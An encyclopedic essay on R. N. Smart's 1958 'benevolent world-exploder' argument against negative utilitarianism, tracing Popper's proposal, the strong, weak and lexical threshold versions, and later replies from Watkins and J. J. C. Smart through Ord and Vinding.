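# R. N. Smart's 1958 argument against negative utilitarianism and the benevolent world-exploder

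## Popper's proposal and Smart's reply, 1945 to 1958

In *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), a two-page article in *Mind*, the British philosopher R. N. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could kill the whole human race instantly and painlessly. If the only moral aim is to reduce suffering, Smart argued, the ruler has a duty to use it. Most people would call that act wicked, and Smart took this as a reason to reject negative utilitarianism.

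Negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. Smart's 1958 argument against it was a reply to Karl Popper, who had proposed something close to it in 1945. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2017) calls Smart's objection the world destruction argument and considers it the most common argument against negative utilitarianism, though he thinks it is overrated.

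### Utilitarianism and Popper's two notes

Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that only the value of outcomes decides whether an act is right. Classical utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed, adds that the value of an outcome is its total happiness minus its total suffering, so the right act is the one that makes this total greatest. Some authors call this view "traditional" or "positive" utilitarianism. Happiness and suffering are on a single scale with zero in the middle, so a given amount of one cancels an equal amount of the other. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism*, a web page by an advocate of the negative view, points out that Sidgwick argued explicitly for this symmetry.

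Popper (1902–1994) was an Austrian-born philosopher, best known for his work on scientific method. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wrote his main political works in New Zealand around the time of the Second World War and described them as his "war effort". The larger of them, *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), traces totalitarian thinking from Plato through Hegel and Marx. Popper opposed plans to remake a whole society all at once. He defended what he called piecemeal social engineering, in which reformers change one institution at a time, watch what happens and correct the mistakes. These reformers still have to decide which problems come first, and Popper's proposal about suffering addresses that choice.

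Popper makes the proposal briefly, in two endnotes, one to chapter 5 and one to chapter 9. In the note to chapter 5, he lists the three principles that seem to him the most important in humanitarian and equalitarian ethics. The first is tolerance towards everyone who is not intolerant and does not spread intolerance, which for Popper includes respect for other people's moral decisions. The second concerns suffering. Popper suggests replacing the utilitarian formula "Maximize happiness" with "Minimize suffering", or at greater length, "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He adds that this can be one of the fundamental principles of public policy, though "admittedly not the only one". The third is the fight against tyranny, by which he means safeguarding the other two principles through laws and institutions rather than through the goodwill of whoever holds power.

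Popper's main reason is that a person in pain makes a direct moral appeal for help, while there is no similar appeal to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. He also objects to treating pain as negative pleasure, because this assumes that enough pleasure can make up for any pain. In his view, pleasure cannot morally outweigh pain, and least of all can one person's pleasure outweigh another person's pain. Where some suffering is unavoidable, as in a famine, he wants people to share it as equally as possible, a requirement that no formula about totals includes. He also draws a parallel with his theory of science, arguing that ethics becomes clearer when its demands are negative, just as scientists do better to aim at eliminating false theories than at reaching established truth.

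The remaining reasons are political. Popper feared that a government with a mandate to maximize happiness would become a benevolent dictatorship. *Karl Popper and Negative Utilitarianism* quotes a passage in which he gives governments the task of combating preventable misery and leaves the pursuit of greater happiness mostly to individuals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds two arguments from his later essays. The first is that people agree more readily about misery, which they know from experience, than about new forms of happiness, which are still theoretical. The second is that no government may use the misery of one generation as a mere means to the lasting happiness of the next. The evils on Popper's list were poverty, unemployment, national oppression, war and disease, and few if any readers would think extinction was a way of dealing with them.

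In the 1952 edition of the book, which Smart used, Popper wrote that the asymmetry between suffering and happiness is "not one for rational argument". In a later edition he wrote, more mildly, that rational argument cannot completely decide it. His proposal therefore rests largely on a moral intuition about suffering, and Smart replied by appealing to one about killing.

Smart's article uses the term "negative utilitarianism" and immediately shortens it to "NU". The term appears in neither of Popper's two notes, although both the encyclopedia and the advocate's page credit him with it.

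### Strong, weak and lexical threshold versions

"Minimize suffering" does not specify how much happiness counts, and the strength of Smart's argument depends on that. If H is the total happiness that follows from an act and S is the total suffering, a classical utilitarian chooses the act with the largest H − S.

Strong negative utilitarianism gives happiness no weight. Knutsson puts it more carefully: an act is right if and only if no available alternative would leave a smaller total of negative well-being. The agent therefore ignores H and minimizes S. Authors who write "negative utilitarianism" without a qualifier usually mean this version, as Smart did.

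Weak negative utilitarianism includes every version that gives some weight to happiness but more to suffering. The simplest form multiplies suffering by a fixed number w greater than 1, so the agent tries to maximize H − wS. With w = 2, two units of happiness offset one unit of suffering.

Lexical threshold negative utilitarianism also gives happiness some weight. Ordinary pains and pleasures trade off against each other, but beyond some threshold, no amount of happiness can outweigh the suffering. "Lexical" refers to dictionary order, in which later letters matter only when the earlier ones are the same. Defenders have to say where the threshold lies. One suggestion is the point at which the sufferer would no longer agree, at that moment, to keep suffering for the sake of anything later.

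Popper's notes do not fit neatly into any of these. He writes that promoting happiness is "much less urgent" than helping those who suffer, which implies that it has some urgency and so points to a weak version. Yet his claim that pleasure cannot outweigh pain includes no threshold and reads more like the strong one. This imprecision mattered little in an endnote about public policy. Smart took the formula "The least amount of avoidable suffering for all" literally and asked what would follow if someone acted on it.

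### The ruler and the weapon

Smart's example takes up a single short paragraph. Laid out step by step, the argument runs like this:

1. The right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, and nothing else counts. (This is the moral premise, and the one under attack.)
2. If the people now alive go on living until they die naturally, some of them will suffer. (This is the empirical premise.)
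3. The weapon would kill everyone instantly and painlessly, so using it would cause no suffering and leave nobody to suffer later. (This is true by the terms of the example.)
4. Therefore using the weapon would leave less suffering than not using it, and the ruler has a duty to use it.
5. Using the weapon would be wicked. (This is the intuition.)
6. Therefore the moral premise is false.

The argument is a reductio ad absurdum, which refutes a claim by deriving something unacceptable from it. It is hard to escape because it relies on such modest assumptions. Smart calls the empirical premise certain, and it is about as safe as a premise can be, because it concerns only the people alive on the day of destruction and requires no forecast about later generations. A single toothache that the weapon would prevent is enough to make it true. The ruler also has no better option. Since the weapon reduces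 human suffering to zero, another policy could at best equal it, and only by abolishing all suffering from that day on.

Popper's word "avoidable" does not protect his proposal from Smart's objection either. It excludes suffering that policy cannot prevent, but for Smart's ruler all human suffering is avoidable.

Smart admits that the example is fanciful, though "unfortunately much less so" than in earlier times. By 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested hydrogen bombs. But the example depends on a weapon that kills painlessly, and real bombs do not. A ruler whose weapon caused burns and radiation sickness would have to weigh that suffering against the suffering it prevented.

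Suppose the future would hold 70 units of happiness and 30 units of suffering, and using the weapon would reduce both to zero. A ruler who accepts strong negative utilitarianism compares 0 units of suffering with 30 and uses the weapon. The ruler would do the same if the future held 7,000 units of happiness, because only suffering counts in the comparison. A classical utilitarian subtracts suffering from happiness, compares 0 with 70 − 30 = 40, and does not use the weapon.

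A ruler who accepts a weak version values the future at 70 − 30w and uses the weapon only if that figure is below zero, which happens when w exceeds 70/30, or about 2.3. If w = 2, the future scores +10 and humanity survives, but if w = 3, it scores −20 and the ruler destroys humanity. More generally, the ruler destroys humanity whenever w is greater than the ratio of happiness to suffering in the lives ahead. Any fixed weight therefore requires destroying humanity in some possible worlds but not in others, and a defender of a weak version can hope that the actual world is one where it survives. A defender of the strong version cannot hope for this, because no amount of happiness would outweigh the suffering.

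On the lexical threshold version, the ruler has to know how bad the worst of those 30 units are, as well as the totals. If all 30 consist of things like headaches and disappointments, they lie below the threshold, and 70 units of happiness may well outweigh them. If even one living person is going to burn to death or be tortured, and this lies above the threshold, then no quantity of happiness can make up for it and the ruler must use the weapon. Among billions of people somebody will certainly suffer like that, so for the world as it is, the lexical threshold version gives the same verdict as the strong one. The two give different verdicts only in a much better world, where there is still suffering but all of it is mild.

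Popper would have objected to the arithmetic, because 70 − 30 assumes the single scale of pleasure and pain that he rejected. The objection does not help him here, because the strong version compares only amounts of suffering. And if one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another person's pain, the 70 units that happy people would enjoy cannot justify the 30 that others would endure, so Popper's own reasoning favours using the weapon. The case against using it comes from the rest of his note, which includes two other principles.

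### Murder, infanticide and abortion

Smart thought the problem extended beyond exotic weapons. He argued that, on negative utilitarian grounds, painless killing benefits the victim, who will suffer no more. He then considered the obvious replies that the victim's family would grieve and might lose their breadwinner, and that without a rule against murder society would become chaotic and miserable.

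Against the first reply, Smart says that grief out of sympathy for the victim would be irrational. The mourners ought to be glad, he says, borrowing from the dirge in Shakespeare's *Cymbeline*, because the dead need fear no more the heat of the sun. He adds that religious people sometimes come near to this attitude, though their reason is that the dead are enjoying heaven. The state could deal with lost breadwinners and social chaos by controlling the practice. It could license murders, or permit the painless killing of infants, as people humanely dispose of unwanted kittens, so long as the balance of the population did not suffer. Abortion would also be right once medical research had found a harmless method. The killing need not even be quite painless, since the toothache and illness that await a man will usually add up to far more than the brief pain of a dagger in the back.

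These cases are weaker than the ruler and the weapon, as the treatment of grief shows. Someone who counts only suffering must count the mourners' grief even if it is irrational, and must also count the fear that a system of licensed murder would spread, however orderly the licensing. An advocate of negative utilitarianism can therefore oppose murder in nearly all real cases by citing the suffering of the people left behind. The advocate cannot make this objection to the weapon, because it would leave no survivors. Smart's general verdict is that the principle will be "unconvincing wherever we are concerned with the cutting-off of life", but the proof depends on the global case.

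Smart argues that classical utilitarianism does better in all these matters because it counts the happiness the dead would have had as a reason against killing, even when a death causes no grief or disorder. He thinks it also accounts for much of what made the negative principle attractive. A happy man suffers hardly less than anyone else under torture, but a victim of torture, especially a young one, may well be less happy afterwards, so even a person who aims only at happiness has a reason to prevent torture. This defence is oddly roundabout, since classical utilitarianism as usually defined subtracts the pain of torture directly, whatever its effect on the victim's later happiness. Smart was working with the bare slogan "Maximise happiness", which does not mention suffering.

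The defence of classical utilitarianism also rests on an empirical premise, and a less secure one. Smart appeals to the enjoyment and happiness "likely to be found in a great number of the lives destroyed". If he were wrong, and suffering outweighed happiness overall, a classical utilitarian would have to use the weapon too.

Smart seems to have felt that the loss of happiness was not quite all that would be wrong with the act. In a footnote he suggests that conscious experience may be so remarkable in itself that it is wrong to deprive the unborn of the chance to "drink the daylight", a phrase he takes from South Sea Pidgin. He grants that this fits less easily into a utilitarian pattern and that "the metaphysics of this feeling are odd", presumably because people who never come to exist are not there to lose anything. The footnote is the only place in the article where the wrong of extinction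 extends beyond the people the weapon kills.

### Popper's other principles

Smart grants that the negative formula has some advantages as a conservative political principle, since people agree more readily on evils than on goods. This is one of Popper's own arguments, but Smart denies that it makes the formula good ethics.

More importantly, Smart also concedes that the example "does not quite work as it stands" against Popper, because Popper had put two other principles beside the one about suffering. Smart abbreviates them as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny". A ruler who kills everybody without asking them is presumably intolerant, a tyrant, or both. Smart then introduces the name "benevolent world-exploder". It seems to answer Popper's warning that maximizing happiness would lead to a benevolent dictatorship, although Smart does not say so.

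Smart has two answers to the difficulty. The first is that tolerance and resistance to tyranny are not basic principles like minimizing suffering, because they are justified simply by their results. He argues that even a tyranny that is benevolent for a generation leads to misery in the long run. This reason doesn't apply to the weapon, because no one would be left to suffer after its use. Smart's reading of Popper is half right. Popper does describe the fight against tyranny as a way to safeguard the other principles, which makes it look like a means. But he doesn't describe tolerance this way. It is the first principle on his list and calls for respect for other people's moral decisions, and most people have decided that they want to go on living.

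Smart's second answer supposes that both principles are basic after all. He says they then conflict with the duty to minimize suffering, and that anyone who takes that duty seriously should "surely" let it override them. He does not argue for this claim, and Popper had not committed himself to it. Popper's note does not rank the principles, and a person who holds three principles can take each seriously without letting any one always override the others.

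Smart's article refutes at most the view that reducing suffering is the whole of morality. Popper held that reducing suffering was one of three principles for governments to use. Against that position, Smart shows at most that the suffering principle needs the other two to restrain it. His argument is still useful to readers who look to Popper's note for a complete ethics, because it shows that the note could not provide one.

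Smart ends the article ironically, asking whether the benevolent world-exploder would not be the saviour of mankind, "and for that matter of the animals too". He does not mention that this extends his opening example, in which the weapon destroys only the human race. If animal suffering counts, the negative utilitarian has a duty to use the weapon only if it also kills the animals, or if they would suffer no more without people than with them. The term "world-exploder" implies that the animals die too. In his last sentence, Smart suggests that the old saying that those whom the gods love die young would take on a new meaning for the sincere negative utilitarian.

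### The author, and a Swedish predecessor

The article is signed "R. N. Smart, University of London". This was Ninian Smart (1927–2001), who soon afterwards made his name in the study of religion and founded the department of religious studies at Lancaster University. Readers often confuse him with his elder brother, J. J. C. Smart, a well-known utilitarian who later endorsed the argument. One online bibliography, for example, credits *Negative utilitarianism* to J. J. C. Smart.

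Some summaries of the article also wrongly attribute to Smart the claim that, for a negative utilitarian, each individual would have a duty to commit suicide. His closest remark is that "racial suicide", the self-destruction of the human race, would benefit its victims if it were painless. An individual duty would not follow in any simple way, because one person's suicide leaves others to grieve and ends any help that person might have given to people in pain.

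Smart was the first to make the argument in English, but the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius had made it against his own view three years earlier, in his book *Fyra dygder* ("Four Virtues", 1955). Knutsson describes that view as a form of consequentialism on which goods cannot counterbalance some evils. This is close to the lexical threshold version of negative utilitarianism, so Hedenius's argument and Smart's had different targets. Smart cites only Popper, not Hedenius.

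The rest of Hedenius's moral theory made the problem acute for him. *Ingemar Hedenius moralfilosofi* (Petersson 2009) sets out the rules he adapted from the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore, under which an act is a person's duty if and only if it has better effects than anything else the person could do at the time. Moral rules about kinds of acts are only rules of thumb. Hedenius says outright that the rule against murder is only approximately right, since it cannot allow for the rare situations in which refraining from murder has worse effects than committing it. So he could not dismiss the destruction of humanity simply because it was murder. But Petersson reports that he also held that a moral norm with "inhuman consequences" is untenable and that we must reject it. Anyone who accepts that test, and agrees that a duty to kill everyone would be inhuman, has to give up either the rule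 that we must always do what has the best effects or the claim that nothing can compensate for some evils.

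## Replies and rejoinders, 1963 to 2008

Philosophers answered R. N. Smart in two ways. Some gave the practical reply that a negative utilitarian would have no reason to try to destroy the real world, because the attempt would fail, cause terror or leave something worse behind. Others gave the theoretical reply that negative utilitarianism, rightly stated, does not require the killing even in Smart's imagined case, where a ruler has a weapon that kills everyone instantly and painlessly.

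Practical replies do not answer R. N. Smart, who drew a conclusion about a moral principle from a case he admitted was fanciful, though they may reassure someone who worries about what negative utilitarians will do. A defender who has only practical replies must also hold that fanciful cases don't count. The Swedish philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist considered that defence in *Future Generations and Interpersonal Compensations* (1995). They thought it matters little if a principle gives strange results in a case that breaks the laws of nature. But they thought a principle should give acceptable results in cases that are merely beyond present technology, since what is technically impossible today may be possible tomorrow. A weapon that kills everyone painlessly seems to be only beyond present technology, so Smart's example is fair by their standard.

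One practical reply is that an indirect utilitarian judges acts by their results but advises people to follow firm rules, such as the rule against killing, because people who calculate case by case usually do worse. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) gives several reasons why this reply fails. The test of rightness stays the same, so killing everyone is still right whenever it leaves the least suffering. The best habits for most people may also be the wrong ones for a president or a dictator, and R. N. Smart's example is about a ruler. And if anyone should calculate, it is surely the person deciding whether humanity continues.

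### Acton and Watkins

The British philosophers H. B. Acton and J. W. N. Watkins discussed the argument in an Aristotelian Society symposium in 1963. Acton replied on theoretical grounds that eliminating suffering differs from reducing it, and that only the aim of reducing it could plausibly replace ordinary utilitarianism. On this view, the ruler who uses the weapon has misunderstood negative utilitarianism.

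J. J. C. Smart, R. N. Smart's elder brother, replied to Acton in 1989 that eliminating suffering is one way of reducing it, and for a negative utilitarian the best way. He compared Acton to someone who says zero is not a number.

He was right that if a principle ranks outcomes by how much suffering they contain, an outcome with none comes first. Acton may have thought that "the least suffering for all" presupposes people who are still there to benefit, as an instruction to reduce the pain on a hospital ward presupposes that the patients stay alive. That reading is natural, but it adds a second aim to the principle, keeping people alive, which does not follow from the aim of reducing their pain. R. N. Smart's *Negative Utilitarianism* quotes Popper as demanding "the elimination of suffering", which does not help Acton either.

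Watkins, a colleague of Popper's at the London School of Economics, called himself "a sort of negative utilitarian" and gave a practical reply. He argued that even if the ruler destroyed all life, living matter might one day emerge from the slime again. Evolution would then start over, perhaps with more pain than humanity would have suffered had it survived. To prevent this, the ruler would have to destroy the possibility of life, and Watkins liked to think that this is beyond human power in principle.

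J. J. C. Smart took this more seriously than Acton's point. He noted that some experts think higher animals evolved only through a long run of lucky accidents, in which case they would probably not evolve again. If those experts are wrong, he argued, the ruler should also destroy the bacteria, plants and insects. If that is impossible, the ruler would still have kept the Earth free of pain for hundreds of millions of years. There may be suffering on the planets of distant stars, but a negative utilitarian has a duty only to reduce suffering as far as possible.

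The appeal to hundreds of millions of years is weaker than it looks. A pause lowers total suffering only if the suffering that follows it is less than the suffering the weapon prevented, and Watkins had supposed that it might be more. The weapon lowers expected suffering only if the probability that sentient life returns, multiplied by the suffering there would then be, is less than the suffering the weapon would prevent. The point about lucky accidents is a reason to think that probability is small, while the length of the pause helps only by leaving less time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

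Nobody knows p or R, so Watkins gives a cautious negative utilitarian some reason to hesitate. The reason is odd, though, because it concerns life that might return from the slime and has nothing to do with the people who would die. If the example is restated so that life cannot return, the ruler has the same duty as before.

### J. J. C. Smart and the rule of thumb

J. J. C. Smart brought his brother's argument to a wider audience in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism* (1973). He outlined and defended utilitarianism in the first half of the book, and Bernard Williams attacked it in the second. Smart begins a short section on negative utilitarianism by saying that "suffering" must mean misery that involves actual pain. Otherwise, he argues, the theory becomes unclear, because people who found a university to give others the happiness of understanding the world could equally claim to be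 removing the unhappiness of ignorance.

He then repeats his brother's conclusion that a negative utilitarian should approve of a tyrannical but benevolent world exploder, who would prevent "infinite future misery". "Infinite" is loose, since he says in the next section that all sentient life on Earth will eventually die out. Like his brother, he notes that Popper had two other principles, and he concludes that Popper was probably not a utilitarian of any kind.

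J. J. C. Smart did not think any of this refuted negative utilitarianism. In his view, a person's ultimate moral principles express attitudes and cannot be proved, so someone might find the theory attractive enough to accept it along with its consequences, though he doubted that many people would. This conclusion is more modest than that of R. N. Smart, who inferred that the principle is false because the act would be wicked. J. J. C. Smart had some reason for modesty, because critics raised similar cases against his own utilitarianism, such as the sheriff who can prevent a riot by framing and executing an innocent man.

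He kept one part of Popper's proposal. He thought "worry about removing misery rather than about promoting happiness" was a good rule of thumb, since relieving misery is usually the most that people can do for each other. Like Popper, he added that people agree more easily about relieving misery than about promoting happiness. Mill and Bentham might disagree over whether poetry is better than pushpin, a children's game, but both would prefer an occasional visit to the dentist to chronic toothache.

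Fricke's German-language essay *Verschiedene Versionen des negativen Utilitarismus* ("Various versions of negative utilitarianism", 2002) explains why giving suffering priority only in practice does not defend negative utilitarianism. Classical utilitarians can do the same and still make exceptions, for instance where a slight pain for one person brings great happiness to another. R. N. Smart's argument is directed only against giving suffering priority in principle, as negative utilitarians do.

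J. J. C. Smart returned to the subject in 1989 with an essay in honour of Watkins, again called *Negative Utilitarianism*. He answered the two symposiasts and argued that it would be uncharitable to read Popper as a negative utilitarian, since Popper would then have been a "singularly muddle headed one". He also claimed that a classical utilitarian could be a benevolent world exploder only if they shared Schopenhauer's belief that most sentient beings are more miserable than happy. Knutsson disputes this claim.

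Two short articles in *Mind* had appeared in the meantime. Fricke mentions A. D. M. Walker (1974) among the philosophers drawn to negative utilitarianism because it seems to demand less of people than classical utilitarianism, which obliges them to go on making others happier. That is a reason to want an answer to the world-exploder argument, but it does not provide one. The title of R. I. Sikora's two-page note, *Negative Utilitarianism: Not Dead Yet* (1976), suggests that the theory had a poor reputation by then.

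### Counting frustrated preferences

Arrhenius and Bykvist considered themselves negative utilitarians in the broad sense that they gave suffering more weight than happiness, but they thought R. N. Smart's argument plainly defeats the strong version if suffering means painful experience. They asked whether the theory would do better if it minimized frustrated preferences instead. Most people want to go on living, and using the weapon would frustrate that preference in billions of people. This reply is theoretical because it changes what counts as bad.

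They raised two objections to it. One is that a frustrated preference needs somebody who has it. Once everyone is dead, what they wanted does not happen, but nobody is left to want it. In the *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ*, an online guide from 2015, defenders of the view propose minimizing frustrated preferences over the whole history of the universe, including those of people who have died. Alternatively, they suggest treating a life as having a goal, which an early death leaves more incomplete than a late one.

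The guide also considers an awkward consequence. If explorers found the graves of an ancient people who had wanted their remains sent to the moon, somebody might now have to send them. The guide answers that probably nobody would, because such a wish would rest on false beliefs, and only the wishes that people would keep if they were fully informed count. A wish that survived that test would count, but this seems tolerable, since people who honour wills and deathbed promises already behave as if the wishes of the dead matter.

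The other objection is harder to answer. Even if the wish to live counts in full, the ruler has to weigh it against all the frustrations that would follow if humanity survived. Suppose, for illustration, that killing a person who wants to live adds 1,000 units of frustration and that an ordinary life contains 10. Killing N people then adds 1,000 × N units. Sparing them adds 10 units for each of them and for each of the M people born later, or 10 × (N + M). Using the weapon becomes the lesser evil once M is more than 99 times N. With about eight billion people alive, that is roughly 800 billion future people. The calculation leaves out the deaths of people born later, most of them presumably against their will, and including those deaths would weaken the defender's case further.

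The *Negative Utilitarianism FAQ* grants that, if future frustrations are that numerous, extinction would be best in theory. But it replies that the killing would be worse if fewer people will live in the future than are alive now, or if later lives will contain almost no frustration. It also argues that, on any view that counts something as bad, one can imagine a future with so much of it that extinction would be better.

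That is true, but the negative preference view favors extinction unusually readily, because satisfied preferences never offset frustrated ones. According to the guide, creating a being with 99 percent of its preferences satisfied makes the world slightly worse.

Arrhenius and Bykvist pointed out that refusing to count people who do not yet exist would not help a defender against the original argument, which needs only the suffering of those now alive. Against the preference version, they imagined present people who will live extremely long and very satisfactory lives, in which small annoyances slowly add up to more than the frustration of being killed. It would be absurd to kill them for that reason. Fricke's account of the preference view suggests an answer. On that account, if a person would rather have the long life, annoyances included, than not have it, their preference for that life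 outweighs the annoyances, so the annoyances could not add up to more than the frustration of being killed.

Fricke thinks the preference view works well for ordinary cases of killing but badly for marginal ones. It implies that a being with no wish to live or die would have to die if a single frustration lay ahead of it, and that having a child always wrongs the child. He therefore suggests counting only the unfulfilled preferences that the agent could have fulfilled.

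This change helps with the ruler, who can easily fulfil the wish of the living to go on living by leaving the weapon alone. The ruler cannot satisfy most of the desires that will go unfulfilled in future generations, so those drop out of the sum, although people who will one day wish they had never been born still count. This seems the most successful of the theoretical replies, but it is a long way from "Minimize suffering". Fricke himself says that his resulting preference views are not fundamentally different from classical utilitarianism.

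In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) similarly replaces suffering with the frustration of needs so that the theory no longer demands the end of all sentient life.

### Adding rights

Clark Wolf (1996) defended the principle that population choices "should be guided by an aim to minimize suffering and deprivation" (quoted in Knutsson). He saw that somebody might propose to carry this out by quietly, secretly and painlessly killing the miserable and needy, and he gave both a practical and a theoretical reply.

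The practical reply is that policy makers rarely face such a choice, and that people would find out about the killings and become more miserable and fearful. This is a good point against a policy of selective killing, but like the appeal to mourners' grief, it does not answer the case of the world-destroying weapon.

Wolf preferred the theoretical reply, which adds a theory of rights. He wrote that, in general, policy makers have no right to decide whether other people's lives are worth living, or whether they should live or die. BLTC Research, through which the British philosopher David Pearce promotes using biotechnology to abolish suffering, makes much the same case in *Apocalypse Now*. Killing the patients might be the easiest way to end chronic pain syndrome, but nobody considers that an objection to seeking a cure, because everyone assumes that the search must respect limits such as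 not killing people.

Whether Wolf's theory is still utilitarian depends on how it treats rights. If rights are rules of thumb that policy makers should respect because doing so usually reduces suffering, the theory is utilitarian, and using the weapon is an exception to the rule. If violations of rights are another bad thing to minimize, the ruler has to compare billions of killings today with all future murders and oppression, which could add up to more if the future is long enough. Rights protect people from the ruler only if they hold even when violating them would have the best results. A theory with such rights is not consequentialist, and therefore not utilitarian.

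Wolf may not have minded this. A duty to reduce suffering within limits set by people's rights is close to Popper's position, which R. N. Smart's example does not refute.

### The pinprick argument

Pearce is a negative utilitarian, but he states the objection more bluntly than most of its supporters. In BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument* (2005), he replies that nobody could painlessly plan and carry out the extinction of all sentient life, and that even thinking about such a project would cause distress. A negative utilitarian therefore need not argue for it in practice.

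But R. N. Smart's ruler already has the weapon and can use it without telling anyone. Even if people learned of the plan, their distress would have to outweigh all the suffering the plan would prevent. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz (2012) doubts that it would, since people will face the terror of death whenever it comes. Pearce concedes that, in theory, if the destruction could be painless, the negative utilitarian is "logically compelled" to accept it.

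The argument in Pearce's title makes this harder to accept. As Knutsson restates it, the world has become a paradise, apart from some suffering that may be mild and brief, and negative utilitarianism implies that someone who could kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly would be right to do so. A defender can point to Auschwitz in the actual world and ask what happiness could make up for it, but the paradise contains only a pinprick. Ingmar Persson (2009) describes a related argument about birth, which goes back to Sikora. If the bad things in a life count against creating it and the good things do not count in favor, it is wrong to create even a superb life that contains one small pain.

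Weaker versions of negative utilitarianism need not require destroying the paradise. If it contains 7,000 units of happiness and a pinprick counts as a thousandth of a unit of suffering, a fixed weight on suffering would have to exceed seven million before killing the inhabitants became a duty. Fricke questions what could justify any such weight. We can put happiness and suffering on one scale only by asking people which mixtures of the two they would choose to live through. If a woman would gladly accept a certain pain for a certain pleasure, on what grounds could a philosopher tell her that the pleasure ought to be twice as great?

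Bruno Contestabile, on his website Socrethics, suggests the lexical threshold version instead. A pinprick falls below any plausible threshold, so this version does not require destroying a paradise whose only suffering is a pinprick, though it would still require destroying the actual world.

Contestabile also mentions the idea that only a person's own happiness can make up for their suffering. Fricke develops this in detail by subtracting each person's suffering from their happiness and then counting only the people for whom the result is negative. Everyone in the paradise has far more happiness than suffering, so the pinprick doesn't matter. Fricke compares the theories using two people and three possible worlds. The last column of the table adds the ruler's weapon to Fricke's example.

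| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person: happiness / suffering | 2 / 5 | 4 / 6 | 2 / 6 | 0 / 0 |
| Second person: happiness / suffering | 3 / 1 | 3 / 1 | 6 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Classical utilitarianism | −1 | 0 | **+1** | 0 |
| Strong negative utilitarianism | −6 | −7 | −7 | **0** |
| Uncompensated suffering only | −3 | −2 | −4 | **0** |

Without the weapon, a classical utilitarian would choose World 3, a strong negative utilitarian World 1, and someone who counts only uncompensated suffering World 2, where the first person is least badly off overall. If the weapon were available, the latter two would use it, because the first person's life contains more suffering than happiness in all three worlds. Fricke recognized the problem that counting only uncompensated suffering would justify sacrificing any number of happy lives, if there were no other way, to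 slightly reduce the suffering of one being whose life is a torment.

### The wish to live

In an essay defending Popper's proposal, Erich Kadlec (2008) objected to a more basic claim in R. N. Smart's article, that painless killing benefits the victim. He replied that, apart from a few people in extreme situations, everyone likes to live and would regard being killed as "the greatest evil done to them".

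This is obviously correct as a report of what people think, but whether it saves negative utilitarianism depends on why being killed is an evil. If the evil is what the victims feel, such as fear or pain, then an instant, painless and unexpected death involves none of it, and the strong negative utilitarian must agree with R. N. Smart that the ruler has a duty to use the weapon. If being killed is an evil even when the victims feel nothing, the ruler has a reason to spare them, but reducing suffering is no longer the only moral aim. Kadlec would then have replaced strong negative utilitarianism with another theory, as Wolf did by adding rights and the *FAQ* does by counting preferences.

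## The comparison with classical utilitarianism, 1984 to 2024

R. N. Smart thought classical utilitarianism handles killing better than negative utilitarianism does, because it counts the happiness the dead would have had. But it also counts the happiness of anyone who replaces them. Dale Jamieson wrote in *Utilitarianism and the morality of killing* (1984) that many philosophers had rejected total utilitarianism partly because of the replacement argument. According to this argument, a utilitarian cannot object to someone painlessly killing everyone now alive, as long as equally happy people who would not otherwise have lived replace them. Total happiness stays the same, so for a utilitarian the killing is permissible, and it is a duty if the replacements would be even slightly happier.

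Ethicists already knew a smaller version from debates about eating meat. *Taking Life* (National Humanities Center, 2011), by the utilitarian Peter Singer, describes the claim that killing an animal is no loss if another animal with an equally pleasant life replaces it. Whether a utilitarian has to agree depends on whose good counts. On the "total" view, the happiness of beings who exist only because of our choice counts as much as anyone's. On the "prior existence" view, only beings who already exist or will exist anyway count. A utilitarian who takes the prior existence view can refuse to replace humanity, but seems to have no reason to avoid conceiving a child who is certain to be miserable. Classical utilitarians usually take the total view.

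Singer held that animals without self-awareness are replaceable and persons are not. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, argues that Singer's main support for the claim about persons fails. Singer relied on a "debit view", which treats a new preference like a debt that is cancelled when the preference is satisfied, so creating satisfied people gains nothing. This is close to the negative preference view, so Singer's case against the replaceability of persons relied on something like the asymmetry that R. N. Smart had attacked.

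Philosophers continued to debate killing and replacing individual animals or infants, as Evelyn Pluhar did in *Utilitarian killing, replacement, and rights* (1990). According to Knutsson, the argument about killing and replacing everyone barely appeared in the academic literature after 1984, while authors kept citing Smart's argument against negative utilitarianism.

### Ord's essay and Vinding's answer

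One of those authors, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, posted *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* on his website in 2013. He wrote it for friends in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, after he was surprised to find that some of them were negative utilitarians.

Ord takes the world destruction argument further than Smart. He says a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means", since the suffering involved would be small compared with that of everyday life. His argument therefore doesn't need a painless weapon, but it depends on an estimate of how much suffering a violent end would cause, and a violent attempt that left survivors might make things worse.

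Ord also applies the point to a single death. For a negative utilitarian, he says, your mother's death is about as good for her as having all her suffering removed and living out her days in bliss. On the strong version, the two are exactly as good for her, because both reduce her future suffering to zero. Ord doubts that the family's grief would outweigh this benefit, especially since she would otherwise die later and cause almost as much grief then.

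Several of Ord's objections do not involve killing. Suppose everyone would gladly accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. A negative utilitarian who gives suffering more than twice the weight of happiness has to prevent the exchange, even though it would make everyone better off in their own judgment. A classical utilitarian would approve of it, which is a real advantage of the classical view.

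Ord had written that he knew of no mainstream philosopher who had ever supported negative utilitarianism. Magnus Vinding replied in *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), published by the Center for Reducing Suffering. Drawing on a list by Knutsson, he names several philosophers who held the theory or something like it, including Watkins, Wolf and Thomas Metzinger.

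Ord and Vinding also disagree about Popper. Ord reports that Popper answered Smart in an addendum to a later edition of *The Open Society*. According to Ord, Popper supposed that the unpleasant conclusion would follow if "Minimise suffering" were a criterion of right action, but said he had meant it only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. Vinding objects that Popper called the fight against suffering a duty and never exempted individuals from it, though he agrees with Ord that Popper was not a utilitarian.

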